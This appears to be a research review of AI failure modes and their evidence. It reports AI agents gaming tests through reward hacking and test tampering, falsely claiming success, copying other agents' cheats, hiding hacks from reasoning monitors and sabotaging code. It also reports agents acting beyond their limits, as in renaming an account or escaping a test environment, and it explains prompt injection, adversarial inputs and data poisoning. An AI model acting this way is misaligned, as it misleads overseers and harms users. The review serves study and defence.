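Many systems use a model's confidence to decide what to do with its answer. A bank might release payments with a fraud score below 0.05, send those between 0.05 and 0.5 to a reviewer, and block the rest. This works only if the model is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out as predicted.

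The usual measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95 per cent but it is right only 85 per cent of the time. For the other 400, average confidence and accuracy are both 60 per cent. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

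A model with a low ECE may still not be useful. If 4 per cent of a hospital's patients have sepsis, a model that assigns every patient a risk of 4 per cent has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who don't. Because ECE averages over the patients in each bin, overconfidence about one group can also be cancelled out by underconfidence about another. Distribution shift can harm calibration too. When the prevalence changed at the clinic, the probability that a patient with a positive test had the disease fell from 67 to 15 per cent, so a model that still reported 67 per cent would have been overconfident by 52 points.

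Further training can make a language model less calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions of 0.007 after the model's initial training on text, and 0.074 after the further training that made it a helpful assistant. GPT-4 is an old model, but the example shows that developers cannot assume a model will stay calibrated from one stage of training to the next.

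### Fabricated answers

A language model that lacks a fact can still produce a fluent but false statement in its place. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court. They also cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) explains such answers in two stages. The first is initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. The researchers show that if 20 per cent of such birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of them wrong, even if the text contains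 no mistakes.

The other stage is the way developers score models. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help, so a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

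*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent, and 9 points for 90 per cent. To get the best expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise decline.

The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model declined 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses 1 point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores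 −4.

The argument about incentives seems sound, but the remedy depends on calibration. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident about a set of questions and right about 60 per cent of them. At a threshold of 75 per cent, it will answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. The penalty gives developers a reason to correct this overconfidence in training, but does not by itself enable the model to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

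A fabricated answer is hard to spot because it reads like a correct one. The most reliable check is external, such as software that looks up each cited case in a legal database. An engineer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the details change. This catches fabrications that vary between attempts, but models often repeat the same mistake, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed in its tests of easy questions.

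### Reward hacking

Developers train many models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), the early catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, attributes *reward hacking* to a mismatch between the reward the designer specified and the one they intended.

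Suppose a developer wants a model to write working software. The developer cannot measure "working" directly, so the scoring program counts how many tests the software passes. Over thousands of attempts, the model will sometimes produce code that passes without solving the problem, perhaps by returning the exact values the tests check for. Training reinforces these attempts because they get full marks. The scoring program has worked as written, and the score rises just as it would if the model were improving.

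Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the highest rates in the same test, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

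The rate of cheating also depends on what agents are told about the scoring. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), experimental agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Similar instructions are very common in real workplaces and test suites, though this one arguably came close to inviting cheating.

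Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents. A language model tagged 217 of the 3,607 published reports as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these reports, and the number of tasks the agents attempted is unknown, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Users probably under-report reward hacking compared with failures such as deleted files, because a user who sees all the tests pass has no reason to complain.

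Penalising any mention of a shortcut in a model's written reasoning may make shortcuts harder to detect without reducing them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The use of terms associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

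If hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. An engineer who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode was one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Cheng, who drew attention to the passage, gives another reason for caution in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026): Gemini 3.1 Pro could control the content of its written reasoning better than any current model, and nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

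Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task where it began. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempted to sabotage software, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it acted as an agent. The researchers got better results by preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. That last approach seems to have stopped the model from carrying the behaviour into other settings.

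For an engineer responsible for one system, the most practical warning sign may be a gap between results on visible and hidden tests. If an agent's code passes 98 per cent of the tests the agent can see but 70 per cent of those it can't, something is wrong with either the code or the tests. The hidden tests remain useful only if their results are not included in the training score.

### Altered inputs

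Security engineers commonly ask whether an attack damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning whether it lets outsiders see, change or block something they should not. Siva Kumar and colleagues sort their intentional failures this way, and note that seven of their eleven kinds of attack break no traditional access rule. The attacker sends queries or contributes data much as any user could, so tools that detect break-ins may record nothing unusual.

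In one such attack, someone changes an input so that the model gets it wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention an X-ray that a classifier labelled abnormal after researchers added noise to it. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that an image recognition system classified as a rifle. These attacks compromise the integrity of the output. They work because a model with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, can be extremely sensitive to small changes in them. Saria and Subbaswamy treat this sensitivity as separate from distribution shift, since a model that performs well at a new hospital may still have it.

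Much research on attacks concentrates on input changes too small for people to see. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that such attacks were not a significant concern for the deployed systems they examined, which had millions of users. Few real attackers can adjust individual pixels, and none has to keep the changes small. They mention researchers who made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of stop signs and lane markings onto the road.

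Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software, so a burst of rejected or odd inputs from one source is a warning sign, and a system can stop answering that source. In video, deceptive objects tended to fool the model in only some frames, so inconsistent results between frames are another sign. Disagreement between different kinds of sensor can also help defenders detect an attack. But because models are statistical, as Evtimov and colleagues point out, a defender often cannot tell an attack from an unfamiliar but legitimate input.

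### Poisoned data and compromised components

An attacker who can add to the training data can change the model itself. In a study that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers corrupted the training data for a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. When 8 per cent of the data was malicious, the recommended dose changed by about 75 per cent for half the patients.

Poisoning a large language model can take a smaller share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a harmless backdoor, which made models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This held for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The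 paper does not show that the same number of documents would produce more complicated behaviour or work in the largest commercial models. Still, the result undermines the idea that a bigger training set dilutes the poison.

A poisoned model can be hard to recognise from its test results. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a street sign classifier that worked normally except that it read a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Standard tests would miss this because no standard test set contains the sticker. A defender is more likely to notice signs of poisoning earlier, in the records of where the data came from, such as a sudden influx from one contributor, a cluster of near-identical examples, or labels that conflict with those of similar examples. If a system learns continuously from its users, as Microsoft's Tay chatbot did in 2016, the first sign may be a rapid change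 in its output.

Most developers use some models or software libraries made by others, so an attacker can also tamper with these before they reach the developer. A compromised library can expose data, change outputs or shut the system down. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that in one public collection of image models, 22 had no hash and another had a hash that did not match its authors' version. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher released, so the check won't detect a backdoor the publisher planted or poisoned data the publisher unknowingly used in training.

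### Extraction of data or models

Some attacks take information without disrupting the system. An attacker who studies a model's answers may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or recover parts of that data, which might include medical details. An attacker can also use the answers to build a copy of the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which researchers reproduced a credit-risk model from 1,150 queries in under ten minutes.

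These attacks compromise confidentiality, and the model may answer every query correctly, so a catalogue that defined failure as wrong output would omit them. Defenders can find most of the evidence in the query log, for instance an account that sends far more queries than its purpose requires, or queries that cover the possible inputs more evenly than a real customer's would. A patient attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Limits on the number of queries and the detail in each answer make copying harder but also inconvenience honest users.

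### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it consults as one sequence of text, and it has no dependable way to treat some of that text purely as information. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes how an attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in content that an agent will retrieve, such as a document, web page, support ticket or tool output. If the agent follows them, the attacker controls it without having had access to the system.

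Under indirect prompt injection, a model that only summarises web pages might give a false summary, which is a failure of integrity. An agent that can read a user's email and send messages might also disclose private information. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for this attack, so it is no longer confined to research.

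An injection usually shows in the agent's actions. For example, a user asks for a summary of a document, and the agent tries to send an email or contact an unrelated web address. Software outside the model can check for such mismatches and block the action. Filters can also scan retrieved text for instructions, but many harmless documents contain them, including most manuals.

Developers also train models to resist attacks by showing them examples. But according to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and a large collection of successful attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times. A team with 5,000 successful injections may have found three weaknesses or three hundred, and it cannot tell which from the number of examples. This is a practical reason to catalogue failure modes as well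 as store examples.

### One weakness, two probabilities

The same weakness often allows both accidents and attacks. Evtimov and colleagues found systems in which one model acted on the output of another. If the first model failed to stop an invalid input, the second had to work on data outside its proper range. The second model behaved unpredictably when the input was merely unusual, but an input designed by an attacker fully compromised the system. A check on the first model's input would have helped in both cases, so it makes sense for an engineer to record the two failures together.

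The chance of failure has to be worked out separately, though. For accidents, it is an average over ordinary use:

P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) × P(failure | *x*)

Without an attacker, a very rare input contributes very little to the sum. An attacker chooses *x*, so its frequency in ordinary use no longer matters. The risk then depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack and whether they can find an input that works before they run out of time, money or patience.

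Suppose the bank's detector has a blind spot that covers one in 10 million ordinary payments, and each such payment costs the bank £900. At a million payments a day, the bank loses money this way about once every ten days, or roughly £33,000 a year, and might reasonably accept the loss. If a gang then discovers the blind spot and sends 1,000 such payments over a weekend, the bank loses £900,000, even though the detector is as accurate on ordinary payments as it was before.

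The rule of three is little help against an attacker, who looks for inputs unlike the tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and against prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. Most had originally let through almost no attacks, but when the researchers designed attacks specifically for each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of them.

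An average success rate can be misleading even when it comes from real attackers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, and reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each, although participants made over 1,200 attempts each on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 94 per cent of the time. Some participants may have made only a few attempts, and each attempt is a single message in a longer conversation, but ability or persistence clearly varied a great deal. An engineer therefore learns little from the average about how a system will fare against a determined expert.

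Evtimov and colleagues suggest that defenders estimate an attacker's costs and likely gains, then try to make the attack cost more than it is worth. Fixes can also affect accidents and attacks differently, because attackers adapt. If a bank retrains its detector on the payments it missed, accidental misses of that kind should become rarer and stay rare, because honest customers will not change their habits in response. A gang trying to evade the detector, however, will start looking for another blind spot.

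## What further failures appear when models act as agents?

An agent can fail in all the ways described so far, and also in ways that come from acting repeatedly on its own results. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it a text containing the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened. The model replies with an action, such as a search or a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

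One failed run shows several of the weak points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company's chat system, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

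### What can fail at each step

The goal may lack something the agent needs. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, read 170 failed runs and, in each, labelled the first failure from which the agent never recovered. In 39 failed runs of a simulated shop's customer service agent, the most common label was an under-specified request, at 33 per cent. In another 15 per cent, the agent misunderstood what the customer wanted and made the wrong plan.

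A plan can also be wrong even when the agent has all the information it needs. The agent that renamed its account made a bad decision outside the scope of its task, though it had not misread anything. Wang and colleagues traced 42 per cent of 95 failed runs to wrong decisions made with adequate information. Other agents have a sound plan but don't follow it. Failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan make up about 24 per cent of Barke and colleagues' collection.

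When an agent calls a tool, it may choose the wrong one, leave out a required detail or invent one. Only one of the 170 runs failed decisively because of an invalid call, probably because a tool that rejects a call usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again. Calls that a tool accepts can do more damage. Wang and colleagues found agents that passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

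An agent that retries a payment request may charge the customer twice. Ordinary payment software attaches an identifier to each request so that the recipient can ignore duplicates. An agent writes the request again from scratch, perhaps in a different form, so an identifier derived from the new version may not match the original one.

Misreading a tool's result was the most common decisive failure in Barke and colleagues' collection, accounting for about 31 per cent of runs. In one example, an agent acting as a shop assistant looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, which did not match the tool's response. Their diagnostic software caught the mistake by recounting the options. They ran the shop tasks with GPT-4o, an old model, so current agents may well make fewer such mistakes.

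Many agents also write notes to a memory that outlasts a single conversation. A stored note can be intact but false, so the usual checks for corrupted files won't catch it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports that errors in models with long-term memory can persist over several turns, mainly through updates to the memory. Correcting the memory update worked better than correcting only the questions and feedback that the error had affected, and correcting both nearly eliminated the remaining error.

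Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways this can go wrong: stopping before the task is complete, continuing after it is complete, and repeating earlier steps without a reason. The agent waiting for Alex Turner kept repeating itself. A limit on repeated steps would have ended that run sooner, but the agent still would not have found the code or restored the account's name.

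### How an early error is carried forward

Each result becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so one error can affect every later step. To find where such errors begin, Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which people had marked the decisive mistake. In those runs, the median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run.

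In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in a different form. Engineers sometimes save an agent's state at intervals so they can return to an earlier point. Claude judged that returning to a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

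These figures cover only failed runs. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects itself, the run may succeed and be left out of the sample, so the study cannot show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Claude did all the labelling in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the only human check on its labels was the marks in Who&When. The starting point Claude chose was within one step of the human mark in 52 of 88 runs and earlier than the mark in 37.

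Agents recover from many mistakes. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files. Each run averaged nearly seven failures, of which only one was, by definition, decisive. Some of the others were consequences of the decisive failure, and the agents had recovered from others. An engineer who blames the first visible mistake may therefore spend time on one that didn't cause the run to fail.

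The rule for choosing the root cause also changes the totals. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that led to the final failure, whereas Bi and colleagues look for the one that best explains the poor outcome. Wang and colleagues attribute 11 per cent of failures to misread or overlooked results, about a third of the share in Barke and colleagues' collection. The two studies differ in both samples and definitions, and it is often hard to tell whether an agent misread a result or read it correctly and then decided badly.

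### Why a failed task can end in a success message

An agent writes its final message from the record of the run and may not check the outside world again. If the record contains a false belief, the message will probably repeat it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. Some of its evidence comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can check the database regardless of what the agent writes. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 per cent of failures were false successes. Agents would read data without changing it and then claim to have completed the task. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed to be done after very little exploration.

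The 75.8 per cent is a share of failed tasks, not of all tasks. Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks and always reports success when it does. It would then falsely report success on about 7.6 per cent of all tasks, and roughly one in thirteen of its success messages would be false.

Using a second model to judge the transcript may not solve the problem, since such judges tend to treat confident wording or a long series of actions as evidence of success. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with teams of agents. Faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal, and model judges give conflicting accounts of what went wrong. Checking the database, sent messages or files is more reliable where an engineer can do it.

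Developers have begun to track false claims of success in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores them in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In one card, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

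Sometimes no agent wrote the final answer. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the coordinating agent crashed. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed its own final answer. Who&When's annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

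### Silent failures in one production system

A model can also turn errors into plausible text when nothing in the system checks its input. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. The assistant is in continuous use, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator stayed green.

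One job looked for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character in the notes caused a request to a model to fail with an error message. The job's logging function wrote this message to the same channel as the results, so the next step stored it as a theme. Another model, asked to find connections among the themes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel kept them from being stored as themes.

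In another incident, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the system reserved for a health check. As long as the file had anything in it, the model answered every message with a short health signal, which the system removed before delivery. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error went unnoticed. Eight involved a forgotten operational step or a diagnostic tool that could not detect the problem. Five involved errors that some layer of software suppressed or stripped of useful detail. Four came from false assumptions in the design, four from fabricated output, and one from a quirk of the operating environment. In the longest incident, which lasted 60 days, a backup was failing because the operating system denied it access. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty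 output looked normal.

People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70 per cent of the failures. Its 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because any failure they caught would not have become a silent incident and so would not be in the sample. Wu also found that the system's regular audit could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance, though checks added afterwards give at least partial protection against repeats of 13.

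A single system can show that these mechanisms exist and how long they can stay hidden, but not how common they are elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system, and no independent annotator checked the labels. The count excludes any failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### What issue trackers show

Issue trackers, where developers report and discuss software faults, provide much larger samples. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) started with 40 popular GitHub projects and filtered their closed issues and accepted code changes down to 13,602 that concerned faults. They drew a random sample of 385, keeping each kind of project in proportion. Two researchers read the sample in batches of 25 and developed categories as they went.

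The researchers sorted the faults into 34 types in four groups. Infrastructure was the largest group, with 155 faults, followed by reasoning and control with 86, context and memory with 67, and tools and integration with 62. The most common root cause, at 28.0 per cent of the faults with a listed cause, was a data schema mismatch, in which one component passes data in a form that another does not expect. In one project, a function returned nothing where the next step expected a group of values, and the program crashed. The second most common, at 21.9 per cent, was dependency drift, in which outside software that the agent needs has changed or is no longer compatible. The agent framework crewAI failed to install on Windows because it relied on a library that did not support Windows.

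Many of these are familiar software faults, and some symptoms point quite reliably to a cause. Of 28 errors in installing dependencies, 26 came from dependency drift. Only 24 faults showed up as strange behaviour by the agent itself, and the researchers traced half of those to how the system tracked its state.

Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average. Of these, 83.8 per cent said the list broadly covered the faults they had met. This is good evidence that practitioners recognise the faults, but not that the list helps them find or fix one. Some respondents contributed to the same projects, and fewer than half had a year's experience with agents. Respondents also pointed out gaps, including output that is valid in form but wrong in content, poor coordination between agents, and agents that keep calling services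 after finishing a task. Steps that require human approval can also fail.

Which failures look common depends heavily on where the reports come from. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 episodes from GitHub, using the same 65 failure types for both. The GitHub episodes came from 467 issues and code changes in 229 projects.

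| Failure type | Share in research papers | Share on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input has the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

The 0.7 per cent for planning is not evidence that agents plan well. When a program crashes, a developer can often find the faulty line, correct it and close the issue. A bad plan may produce no error message and leave nothing in the project's code to correct, so nobody reports it. Shah and colleagues' sample has the same bias, because it contains only closed issues and accepted changes. Its margin of error, about five percentage points, applies to the 13,602 reports and not to failures in use. Research papers are also biased, because researchers choose which failures to study. Li and colleagues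 therefore treat their percentages as measures of which failures appear in each source, not of how often failures occur.

Li and colleagues also recorded what was responsible for each failure, because the same symptom can require different repairs. A tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument or because the service was down, and changing the agent helps only in the first case. The largest group on GitHub, with 771 episodes, was failures to carry out actions during a task. They attributed 61 per cent of these to conditions outside the agent and 39 per cent to the agent. They inspected 50 of these episodes and found a visible fix for 17. All ten fixes for failures with outside causes were made outside the agent, and four of the seven fixes for agent failures changed the agent.

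Li and colleagues tested their list on 69 failures from later papers, and 68 fitted. But the list includes general categories for failures with too little evidence for a specific label, which makes new failures easier to fit.

### Several agents together

When several agents share a task, they can also misunderstand, mislead or fail to check one another. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 failure modes of multi-agent systems. According to Wu, it is based on more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven agent frameworks, and the annotators agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1.

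MAST has three categories. The first covers specification problems: disobeying task instructions, disobeying an assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and failing to detect when to stop. The second covers misalignment between agents, which includes failing to ask for clarification and drifting from the task. The third covers verification problems, in which a team of agents stops too early, checks too little or checks incorrectly.

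These labels describe what an observer can see in a run, which does not always show an engineer what to fix. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification" and traced the failures to five origins. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, sixteen with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread result and two with a defective task description. A verifier that checked the source of each claim might have caught the fabrications, but it would not have detected that the team was answering the wrong question.

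MAST also leaves out much of what developers report. When Li and colleagues matched their own failure types to it, 63 per cent of the GitHub episodes had no counterpart, although they acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST had a shared coordinator and workspace, whereas agents that work for different people may hold private information and have conflicting duties. An action that is faithful to one person can then be a failure for another. Some MAST modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise in that setting.

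Agents often lose information when they hand work to one another. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never received the real question. Perhaps more often, an agent passes on a summary that omits a detail. If one agent writes "probably 2019, not checked" and the next shortens this to "2019", a third cannot tell that the date is doubtful. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes how agents may preserve, soften, correct or amplify an early false claim as they pass it along.

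Adding agents does not restore lost information unless those agents gather new information. Pan and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a single ideal decision-maker with all the evidence can do at least as well as a chain of agents that receives no new information from outside. Real models are not ideal and may struggle with that much evidence, so dividing the work can still help. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation in some hierarchies made agents violate their permissions more, even when they completed more tasks.

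### Cheating that spreads

Agents that read one another's work can copy bad behaviour as well as mistakes. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

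Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's program. Software marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94 per cent cheated when they saw an accepted cheat. The first-round cheating mentioned earlier came largely from the sentence telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without that sentence.

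Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may seem to give permission, or that it may demonstrate a method that works, which no honest program in the record can do. The labels affected how agents behaved, which supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

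Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ordering of the models may depend on the setting, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the overall figures mostly describe that model. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

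Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. If the 2 per cent figure includes those submissions, part of the gap reflects the difference between the problems rather than the influence of neighbours.

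These results give engineers another reason not to treat agents' failures as independent, besides the correlation between models discussed earlier. Warnings can help, but they work less well once the record has marked a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 per cent cheated if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying remains untested.

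## What do existing catalogues offer practitioners?

Engineers can start from a published catalogue when checking a system for the failures described so far. The main catalogues differ in their intended readers, how they sort failures and what they record about each one. Security specialists wrote most of these catalogues, which tend to describe attacks more fully than accidents.

### The 2019 catalogue

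Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* to cover attacks and accidents in one place, in terms that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could share. Existing lists covered one or the other. Researchers had also published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the two years before November 2019, and Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that these readers could not keep up.

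Siva Kumar and colleagues tried an early version of their document on security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments. Software developers and lawyers often mistook unfamiliar failure modes for ordinary software attacks, such as data theft, so the researchers revised the document to stress how machine learning failures differ from ordinary ones.

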